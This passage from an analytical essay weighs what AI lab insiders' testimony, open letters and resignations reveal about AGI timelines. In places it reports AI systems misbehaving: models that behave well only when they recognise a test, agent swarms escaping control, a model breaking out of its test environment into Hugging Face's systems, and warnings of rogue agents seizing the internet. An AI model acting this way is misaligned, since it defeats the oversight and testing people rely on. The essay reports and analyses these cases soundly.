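The probabilities of disaster don't imply timelines. Coxon could believe that humanity will probably lose control whether he expected AGI in 2027 or 2040, and Turner's one in three is also compatible with either date. Menin asked the companies for a probability of disaster too. In ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answers "I don't know" and adds that it doesn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these would be acceptable. Menin called the response "flippant at best". Dwyer's argument resembles Harris's and has the same weakness,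 since a council might reasonably sacrifice much more to avoid a 20% risk than a 1% risk.

### What testimony adds to an essay

Hearing transcripts let people check testimony years later. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* provides a searchable transcript of the New York hearing, which lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers. The transcript of the 2024 Senate hearing matters even more for judging timelines, because Saunders's 10% figure isn't in his written statement.

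Questioning can also make claims more precise by drawing out concessions that a witness might not include in an essay. Hawley asked Toner whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been accurate when he told the Senate that the company tested its systems extensively before release. Toner had publicly accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about safety, so Hawley may have expected her to say no. She replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the real question was how much testing was enough.

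SpaceXAI testified at a follow-up hearing later in October. Speaker Menin said it took a subpoena and the threat of further legal action to get the company to testify, and BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* quotes her calling its testimony "simply unacceptable".

The council is also considering giving whistleblowers part of the fines paid by AI companies that break the law. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes Menin as saying that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard". The payments could encourage people to report violations, but they would not reward forecasts of AGI.

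Penalties for lying also deter false factual claims more than insincere forecasts. Saunders would have taken a serious risk by inventing his claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4, since former colleagues could have contradicted him. His statement that AGI was plausible within three years would be perjury only if he didn't believe it, which would be very hard to prove. The oath is therefore some evidence of his sincerity, but not of the forecast's accuracy.

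If Blumenthal had asked more specific questions, such as which gaps Saunders expected labs to close first and by when, the subcommittee could have started checking Saunders's forecast long before September 2027.

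## Open letters and resignation statements about what insiders believe

Senators had only Toner's and Saunders's testimony about what people at OpenAI believed. Many other insiders have made similar claims in open letters and in public replies to a colleague's resignation. Their statements are good evidence that many people who build AI are afraid of it, but much weaker evidence of when they expect AGI.

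### *A Right to Warn*

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the letter that Saunders later attached to his testimony. TIME counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees among them. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The AI researchers Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

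The signatories claimed that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and can't do, how well their safeguards work, and how likely various kinds of harm are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with the public. That left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but many had signed confidentiality agreements that stopped them from speaking.

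The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by withholding financial benefits that people had already earned.
2. They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
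4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth demand, which went furthest, was that staff be free to go to the public until the anonymous process existed. The signatories accepted that staff should try that process first once it was in place. OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and was proud of its safety record.

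The letter gives no date for AGI and never uses the term. Of the secrets it describes, only those about capabilities bear on timelines, and they could imply shorter or longer ones, since the signatories mentioned "limitations" as well. They were right that such secrets existed, since OpenAI, for instance, had not yet revealed the method behind o1. But the existence of secrets doesn't show whether AGI is close, and somebody who thought it was 30 years away could have signed the same text. Kokotajlo and Saunders, who both signed, gave dates elsewhere.

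Two well-known resignation statements from the period warn about AGI but don't include a year for its arrival. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that people were long overdue in taking the implications of AGI seriously (Fortune, 2024). Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025). He added that no lab knew how to align AI and that racing made it less likely that anyone would find out in time.

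### *Pacing the Frontier*

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out in July and had about a hundred times as many signatories as the first. It had 1,134 on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its website later listed 1,171. By 9 September the total had passed 1,300 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

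This letter's signatories wrote that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They found it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but saw a real risk that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

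Many of the signatories were very senior, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief executive and chief science officer, and Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They should know what their companies believe, so the sentence about automating research is much better evidence of those beliefs than a former employee's recollection. It is still a weak forecast, because "could be close" includes neither a year nor a probability, and the signatories attribute the belief to the companies without endorsing it themselves.

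The letter is presented as a statement from current employees, and the first 20 signatories all list a current job. Several of them previously worked at another lab. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, and Leike had moved to Anthropic. Because they signed as people working in the industry, the letter can be used to check what former insiders report about the colleagues they left behind. Those reports match the letter on automated AI research, at least.

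Signing the letter committed people to very little. Signatories asked for the means to slow AI development in case the world needs them. They did not ask for a slowdown now, promise to stop their own work or agree on a date. Schulman said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. News coverage made the request sound stronger. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reports that staff urged the government to slow the pace of AI.

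Signing the 2026 letter was also fairly safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both told CNN that they agreed with the general idea, and Altman had said that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In 2024, no current OpenAI employee had signed the earlier letter by name. Because signing carried less risk in 2026, the signatories are less likely to be a handful of unusually worried people, but their signatures are also weaker evidence of strong conviction. The letter doesn't show how many people saw it and declined to sign, so nobody can turn the count into a share of staff.

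Some of the 76 personal comments beneath the letter go further than the letter. Zhao wrote that the labs were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on "almost every metric of intelligence", which resembles the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Neither gave a date. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace "a shock", and his colleague Stephanie Chan had been surprised "again and again" however often she revised her expectations. If their experience is typical, people in the labs have tended to underestimate the pace of progress, which is some reason to take short timelines more seriously.

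### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was marketing, saying that if anything, many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

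His posts also suggest that the belief was uneven. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly. If he is right about OpenAI, "the people building AI" believe in the danger less uniformly than his best-known sentence implies.

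Coxon did not expose secret research or misconduct, though Axios called him a whistleblower. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he was revealing nothing hidden about what industry leaders believed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at the two companies was real but inadequate.

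As evidence that AI would soon be superhuman, he cited progress that "we have all witnessed" in hacking, research and the ability to gain power and resources. He had worked on pretraining and must have seen unreleased models, but he did not use inside information to make his case. Readers can therefore judge his evidence without relying on his job title.

The length of Coxon's time at Anthropic is disputed, partly because of how he described it. He wrote that he had spent "the last three years doing pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which could mean three years in total or three at each. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, repeats the ambiguity. Coxon then told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before his shares would vest. These figures are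 consistent, because Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before their shares vest. The Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed him gave a similar account in a television interview carried by TPT, saying that Coxon had spent a few years at OpenAI and left for Anthropic "a few months ago".

Other accounts give a shorter time at Anthropic. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) accepts four months but also cites a report that Coxon joined in July and mentions critics who say six weeks. A July start would mean ten weeks at most, which contradicts the four months. Four months is the best-supported figure, though it depends mainly on Coxon's own word. By any of these accounts, he spent most of the three years at OpenAI and had little time to learn what Anthropic's leaders said in private.

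A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that losing his Anthropic shares protects Coxon from the charge of self-interest. The loss protects him only partly, because he still owned shares in OpenAI. But he had also suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, which would be unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

### What his colleagues and chief executive replied

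Within a day, people who still worked at Anthropic had backed Coxon's main claim. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

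Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that this "could happen in the next few years". He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". paddo reports that Marks and Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, Pachocki said the time called for "extreme caution".

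These replies largely make up for Coxon's short stay, since Hubinger and Marks didn't have to rely on what he had overheard. But both work on making AI safe, and people choose that work partly because they think AI is dangerous. Thousands of other employees have stayed silent, which doesn't mean they agree. Senior staff are likely to know more about unreleased models and future plans, so Marks's remark about seniority would be more useful if someone had measured it.

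In a CNN interview on 13 September, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a day earlier, called for a slowdown. Both wanted labs to coordinate on slowing down, and Coxon described a ban as something that might prove necessary. They differed in that Amodei ruled out halting training and proposed to keep building at a pace that Anthropic would set for itself. Comparing the essay with Coxon's posts, paddo overstates this difference by concluding that Amodei agreed about the danger but "prescribed the opposite".

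Amodei gave some support to Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears in public. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. Outsiders can't compare this with what executives say in private, but by September executives were already saying a good deal in public. In July, Amodei had signed a letter about losing control of AI. In a January 2026 essay, which Lockwood quotes, he had written that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor without human help, which left little room for a shorter private timeline. However, Coxon's charge was about fear, and an executive can be frank about dates while sounding calmer than he feels.

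### From a danger to a date

Hubinger's estimate comes with both a probability and a deadline, so it is the easiest of these statements to turn into a timeline. For AI to kill everyone by September 2036, AI capable of doing so must exist by then. Hubinger must therefore give at least a 10% chance to such AI arriving within the decade. How much more than 10% depends on how likely he thinks it is that such AI, once it exists, would kill everyone before the deadline:

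| Chance that such AI would kill everyone by 2036 | Implied chance that it exists by 2036, if the overall risk is 10% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

The same 10% could come from a pessimist who doubts that anyone will build such AI by 2036, or from a relative optimist who is certain that someone will. Hubinger didn't say which row was closest to his view, and his estimate is compatible with both the AI Futures Project's forecast for TED-AI and a median in the 2040s.

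Such AI doesn't have to be AGI, either, as Saunders's examples of bioweapons and cyberattacks showed. Amodei's essay describes a more immediate danger. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, he warned that large groups of rogue agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months. These agents would need to be good at hacking and copying themselves, but not at law or medicine.

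The documents and statements support the following conclusions about dates:

| Source | Words about time | What they imply about dates |
|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | None | Nothing |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Companies "could be close" to automating AI research | The companies take early automation seriously, but the year and probability are unknown |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Superhuman systems "soon"; AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade | People in the labs don't rule out extremely dangerous AI by about 2030 |
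| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% within the next decade | At least a 10% chance of extremely dangerous AI by 2036 |
| Marks, September 2026 | "Could happen in the next few years" | Extremely dangerous AI is possible within a few years, with no probability |

"By the end of the decade" and "within the next decade" sound alike but differ by about six years, and reports soon mixed them up. In paddo's summary, Hubinger puts the risk of extinction at over 10% "this decade", and Axios described all three Anthropic researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans this decade. Hubinger didn't specify in his post whether the risk is spread evenly over the ten years or falls mostly in the 2030s.

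Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about people losing control of AI. Hubinger's forecast is more pessimistic than the similar numbers suggest, because the survey questions had no deadline and he put more than 10% on the next ten years alone. He presumably expects dangerous AI sooner than the survey's respondents did, expects it to be more dangerous, or both.

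### The sceptics' reading

Some critics suspect that the companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, which could raise their valuations and bring in rules that suit the biggest firms. Axios answered that its reporters had been talking with dozens of people inside the labs for months and found them increasingly frightened, but it still called the warnings "vague" and "impossible to validate or appraise". That description seems fair, because sincere fear is a reason to reject the marketing theory but doesn't show how close AGI is.

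Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes a better objection because he accepts that the fear is sincere. He thinks Coxon acted in good faith and that a substantial group of lab employees share his views, though he isn't sure they are a majority. In his experience, people at the labs, especially Anthropic, work with "religious energy" and are often out of touch. Living among colleagues who all expect superintelligence would distort anyone's judgement of technical progress. If so, Hubinger and Marks confirmed that the belief is common at Anthropic but gave no independent evidence that it is true.

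Lambert also disagrees with the technical assumption behind the fast timelines, that AI will increasingly improve itself. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which much of the benefit is lost. Models are superhuman at some mathematics and programming but poor at intuition and creativity, and people still have to decide how to build models and who gets the computers. He thinks human extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological disasters seriously. He concedes that these insiders have been "right again and again" and forecast AI's capabilities better than he could have.

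A reader replied point by point beneath Lambert's post, arguing that the Hugging Face break-in showed that people could lose control of AI even without self-improvement, and that agents that only follow instructions can still be dangerous because someone will eventually give them bad ones. The reader suspected that the underlying disagreement was about whether progress would level off soon. Lambert's position on that question looks weaker than it did in September. The speed-up that METR later found at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with a plateau, and AI seems to be contributing more to its own development than he expected. But the speed-up doesn't show that AI can overcome the weaknesses he lists, which a forecast of TED-AI requires.

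The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the warnings are really about a narrow class of software, namely agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the companies could stop developing the dangerous kind with almost no loss of revenue, and guesses that they carry on because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence.

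Newport is right that the recent break-ins involved agents of this kind, and that AI could do great harm without being superintelligent. But Hubinger wrote about having no plan for "superintelligence", so Newport has replaced Hubinger's claim with a smaller one. The companies would also give up more than Newport acknowledges, because an agent that can work alone for days is much of what they need to automate research. It is also what Aschenbrenner expected them to sell as a remote worker.

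Newport also remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Newport doesn't name the engineer, so the story is weak evidence about insiders in general, but the engineer at least made a prediction that could turn out wrong. Coxon's claim is much harder to refute, because even if humanity is alive and well in 2031, he will still have been right that people building AI thought it could kill everyone by then.

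## Does leaving a lab free people to speak?

Testifying in 2026, Kokotajlo said he had resigned from OpenAI partly to "speak more freely about the industry and where it is headed". Leaving may help people say that an employer is behaving badly much more than it helps them say when they expect AGI. If employment does stop people from doing the latter, former insiders' forecasts should be franker than those of current employees, which would be a good reason to listen to them.

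### What employment holds back

Kokotajlo's career is the best evidence that leaving helps. OpenAI employed him partly to forecast AI, but *AI 2027*, his promised sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", appeared only after he left. If an OpenAI employee had written it, readers would have taken its fictional lab, OpenBrain, as a portrait of OpenAI. Hinton also left Google so he could voice his worries.

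People who stay at a lab have reasons to be careful about what they say. The four current OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024 stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, Kokotajlo told the New York Times in a story carried by the NZ Herald. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the firing may discourage her former colleagues from speaking either way.

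### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, leaving OpenAI could make someone less free to speak. The company paid staff partly in equity, which vested (became theirs) over time. Under the terms they accepted on joining, people who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose even their vested equity. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's version also banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from telling anyone that the agreement existed.

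Kelsey Piper, who broke the story in Vox on 17 May 2024, found two cases in which the documents expired after only seven days. Because OpenAI was a private company, former staff could also sell their shares only at occasional sales that it controlled. According to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, when people objected to the threat of cancellation, the company warned that it could exclude them from these sales instead. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that people who signed became personally liable, without limit, for any later harm they did to the company's finances or reputation.

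Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024, risking the loss of his vested equity. He told the New York Times it was worth about $1.7 million, while TIME put it at about $2 million. He estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's wealth.

In reply to Piper's report, Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and had Altman's signature. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it makes his denial harder to believe. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements.

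OpenAI backed down six days after the first report. In a memo quoted in a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" any vested equity, whether or not they had signed, which covers Kokotajlo. OpenAI also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and release people from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI released "a majority" of past employees, so some may still be bound. OpenAI did not promise in the memo that critics could take part in future share sales.

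In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the SEC has rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. A month later, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Both the complaint and the letter were about the freedom to report to the government, which is narrower than a right to criticise the company in public.

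Because these agreements were secret, nobody outside OpenAI could tell before May 2024 whether a former employee who said nothing bad about the company was content or barred from criticizing it. But the agreements would not obviously have stopped anyone from predicting when AGI would arrive, since "OpenAI will build AGI by 2027" is closer to a compliment than a disparagement. The prediction would become a problem if the speaker added that OpenAI wasn't ready.

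### What still binds people after they leave

Refusing the exit agreement did not release Kokotajlo from the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He can publish a date for AGI and any argument based on public information, but not, for example, the test results of a model that OpenAI has kept secret. So readers can't tell whether Kokotajlo's "private info" or the opinions that Sutskever couldn't discuss rest on a decisive experiment or on office gossip.

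Unsold shares can also make people cautious. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher, with about $700,000 in shares that he couldn't sell until some time after the company went public. Six weeks later, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing, which lengthened his wait. According to Roytburg's *Fortune* profile, *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026), he still posted early the next morning that the leading labs were overvalued, that OpenAI's valuation could plausibly halve, and that former colleagues should sell while they could. His case doesn't show that shares have no effect, because people who keep quiet to protect their shares don't get profiled for speaking out.

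A former employee's next job can also limit what they say. Markov was working at Anthropic by the time he criticised Altman, and Ho was starting a company to sell training data to the labs. Someone who moves to a rival risks fairly little by attacking the old employer, but more by attacking the industry. Former employees often still depend on frontier labs for a living, though this doesn't necessarily make their criticism wrong.

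### Does whistleblower law cover a forecast?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier lab employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to managers with the power to act, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Sayidali and colleagues note that the danger must be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

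The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. People must be reporting a breach to be protected, but they can have already left their jobs. The directive also protects some who go to the public, for instance when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach poses an imminent danger.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further than SB 53 by also covering reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law had been broken and no catastrophe was expected. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who realised in advance that an OpenAI model might escape its test environment, as one did before reaching Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee for warning the government. But Gitau, Sayidali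 and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators whom labs hire to test their models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

Congress has not passed it. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which was still before Congress in early December, according to The Washington Sun. A broader draft, Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that lawmakers were struggling to agree and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

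| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What people can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Managers, the state's attorney general, federal authorities |
| EU AI Act | Protection in force | Breaches of the Act | The employer, authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Breaches of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers | Managers, regulators, the Justice Department, Congress |

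None of the three covers a forecast alone. "AGI will arrive by 2027" doesn't allege a breach, and it isn't specific enough to count as a danger. An employee would have a much better claim under the federal bill if they had told a regulator that an unreleased model could already do most of the lab's research and that the lab had no reliable way to control it. The bill would then protect them for giving officials the evidence behind a short timeline, but not for publishing it, so the public would still see only the predicted date.

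A former insider who forecasts from public information hardly needs these laws, because their old employer can no longer fire them and a forecast based on published data doesn't break a confidentiality agreement.

### Dates from people who stayed

Current staff and executives generally don't give later dates than people who have left, which suggests that employment doesn't keep short timelines out of public view. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor. In September, Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) cited OpenAI's own prediction that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, or by about March 2028. Christiano's personal forecast was "anywhere from several months to several years". Three weeks later Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told the Senate that there was a 50% chance by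 the end of 2028. OpenAI's "might" doesn't mean a 50% chance, so the two forecasts aren't directly comparable, but people could say that automated research could be very close without leaving OpenAI.

Christiano didn't become noticeably more discreet after joining the board, either. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in November that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

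Kokotajlo's own forecasts are a more direct test, because he gave one before he left OpenAI and one soon after, and the date barely changed. In November 2023, while he still worked there, LessWrong published a discussion of timelines in which his median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was four years away, or late 2027. In June 2024, two months after resigning, he told the New York Times that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027.

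The way he talked about the company had changed. He now said that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first. He also said he had been told that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without the approval of a safety board it ran with OpenAI. Some OpenAI staff believed the product contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Microsoft disputed his account at the time. Whoever was right, an employee could hardly have made such a claim in a newspaper.

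So his restrictions at OpenAI seem to have affected the detailed scenario more than the headline date. That is still a significant loss, because readers can see what a forecaster expects at each stage of a scenario and check it as the months go by, which they can't do with a median.

Companies can also publish evidence that a former employee could not disclose without breaching a contract. In September 2026 OpenAI described how far it had automated its own research. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. The company also admitted that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. The evidence that most shortened the AI Futures Project's forecast in November came from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, conducted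 with the company's permission. But companies decide how much outsiders see. Kokotajlo complained to senators that OpenAI had let METR examine only one of several incidents involving rogue agents, and for only six days.

### Dan Selsam's warning from inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Dan Selsam, who had worked at OpenAI for almost five years, published *Personal Statement on AI Risk* without resigning. He works on pretraining and helped develop ways to train models to reason in steps, so he knows the research much better than most people who have left to warn about it.

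His main argument is that better scores on safety tests may prove very little, because models increasingly recognise when people are watching or testing them. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its good behaviour can't show whether it would behave well when free, however many tests the labs run. He concludes that "merely pacing the frontier more carefully" won't be enough, and thinks models may already be close to giving biased advice on how to align their successors.

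Selsam gives two premises for why this could be fatal. The first is that training gives models goals that nobody intended, and that models sometimes do extreme things to achieve them. The second is that overpowering humanity would give a model many more ways to pursue such goals. His evidence for the first premise is the swarms of agents that escaped control earlier in 2026, some of which sacrificed themselves for the group. He argues that nobody would have predicted that behaviour, even knowing every mistake OpenAI had made. The second premise seems hard to dispute, but the first is a weaker guide to future models than he suggests, because a few striking incidents don't show how often such goals would survive better training.

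He is much more cautious about timelines. Like Sutskever, he thinks models learn far less efficiently than people, and he points out that they learn only superficially once in use, but he no longer expects these weaknesses to limit the danger much. He writes that AI has sped up coding dramatically, but that researchers still have to design and interpret ambiguous experiments, decide what to scale up and wait for large training runs to finish. He says there is "no clear trend to extrapolate yet" for these bottlenecks. He sees "a real possibility" of another dramatic improvement in the next few years, but gives no date for AGI.

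Selsam's remark about trends is more useful than many former insiders' dates. Two months later, Lifland and colleagues based one of their 2027 dates on a trend of that kind, in research taste. They had METR's new study and Selsam did not, so they may have found a trend that he couldn't see in September. Still, he does this work at OpenAI and was unsure that any such trend existed, which is a reason to be wary of a straight line through so little data.

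Selsam is also much gentler with his employer than Kokotajlo was. He writes that he is "encouraged" by recent proposals from the leaders of the frontier labs, and he directs his criticism at the technology and the field's methods. Leike made his remark about "shiny products" as he was leaving OpenAI, and Markov attacked Altman's honesty while working at Anthropic. The main exception is Hubinger, who publicly doubted Anthropic's progress on alignment while working there. But Amodei was calling for a slowdown within days, and it is easier for employees to speak up when their boss agrees with them.

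### The dates that employees may keep to themselves

Leaving a lab may do more to free people who expect AGI late than those who expect it soon. Labs raise enormous sums by promising rapid progress, so an employee who says AGI is 20 years away is arguably telling investors that they have overpaid. Toner says many lab staff expected AGI to take 10 or 20 years, yet most of the well-known forecasts people made while working at a lab are much shorter. Karpathy was not working at a lab when he said that useful agents would take a decade.

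Ho's posts fit this explanation, since he went public within a day of leaving, though he gave no date. He told *Fortune* that most of his peers at OpenAI felt comfortable with the huge spending because they expected a breakthrough in recursive self-improvement. He doubts it will come so easily, because models are bad at proposing experiments and at recognising which results matter. He thinks they have improved fastest where answers are easy to check, as in proofs and programs. His new company sells data meant to fix this weakness.

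A few people have said such things without leaving. Selsam's doubts about trends are a mild example. Yann LeCun went much further, arguing for years as Meta's chief AI scientist that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Meta could easily tolerate this because it makes nearly all its money from advertising.

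## Does leaving select for unusual views?

Former insiders could all speak frankly and still give a misleading picture of what lab staff believe. Their forecasts come from researchers who left a lab and then talked about AGI in public. If people who expect AGI soon are more likely to do either, a view that few staff hold can look typical.

### How the two filters combine

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any real lab. Of 1,000 researchers, 200 expect AGI within three years.

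| | Expect AGI within three years | Expect it later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 200 | 800 |
| Leave | 20 (10%) | 40 (5%) |
| Leave and speak publicly | 4 (a fifth of leavers) | 2 (a twentieth of leavers) |

Of the researchers with short timelines, 2% leave and speak publicly, compared with 0.25% of the others. Four of the six who speak, or 67%, have short timelines, compared with only 20% of the staff. Most of the people who leave have longer timelines, but the public hardly hears from them.

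Neither filter is very strong, but their effects multiply. Researchers with short timelines are twice as likely as their colleagues to leave and, once they have left, four times as likely to speak, so they are eight times as likely to do both. The odds that a researcher has short timelines are 1 to 4 among the staff, so they are 2 to 1 among those who leave and speak.

The same rule works backwards. Suppose two-thirds of a lab's public leavers expect AGI within three years. The share of its researchers who agree with them depends on how much likelier such people are to leave and speak:

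| Likelihood of leaving and speaking, compared with other staff | Share of researchers who hold the view |
|---|---|
| 8 times | 20% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| The same | 67% |
| Half | 80% |

No lab is known to have published figures comparing how common short AGI timelines are among its current and former employees. Someone who mostly hears short timelines from former insiders therefore can't tell whether the speakers are a vocal minority or whether the view is even more common among people who stayed.

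The filters matter less when most staff already agree, because they only enlarge an existing majority. If 600 of the 1,000 researchers expected AGI within three years, an eightfold ratio would raise the share from 60% of staff to 92% of speakers.

### What one speaker proves

A single departure is weak evidence of how common a view is. Suppose a listener wants to know whether 200 researchers at a lab expect AGI within three years or only 50, and each researcher who holds that view has a 2% chance of leaving and speaking. The chance that at least one leaves and speaks is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 0.98, if 200 hold the view, and 0.64 if only 50 do. Hearing from at least one is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the number is 200. A listener who began with even odds should move from 50% to about 61% confidence that 200 researchers hold the view, which is a conclusion about opinion at the lab,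 not about AGI.

Four speakers would be much better evidence, since that number is about 14 times as likely to come from 200 believers as from 50. But this assumes the listener knows the 2% rate. If 50 believers each had an 8% chance of leaving and speaking, they would also produce four speakers on average, so a listener who doesn't know the rate can't tell a common view from a rare one whose holders are outspoken.

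It also assumes that people decide independently, which they don't always do. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says he had planned to write about his departure at some point, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more immediately. He warns that within a couple of years people may share the world with AI agents smarter than anyone alive. Benton had left Anthropic about two weeks before publishing this, so he was already a former insider when he backed Coxon's account. The two men decided separately to leave, but the timing of Benton's statement depended on Coxon's.

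### Shared sources

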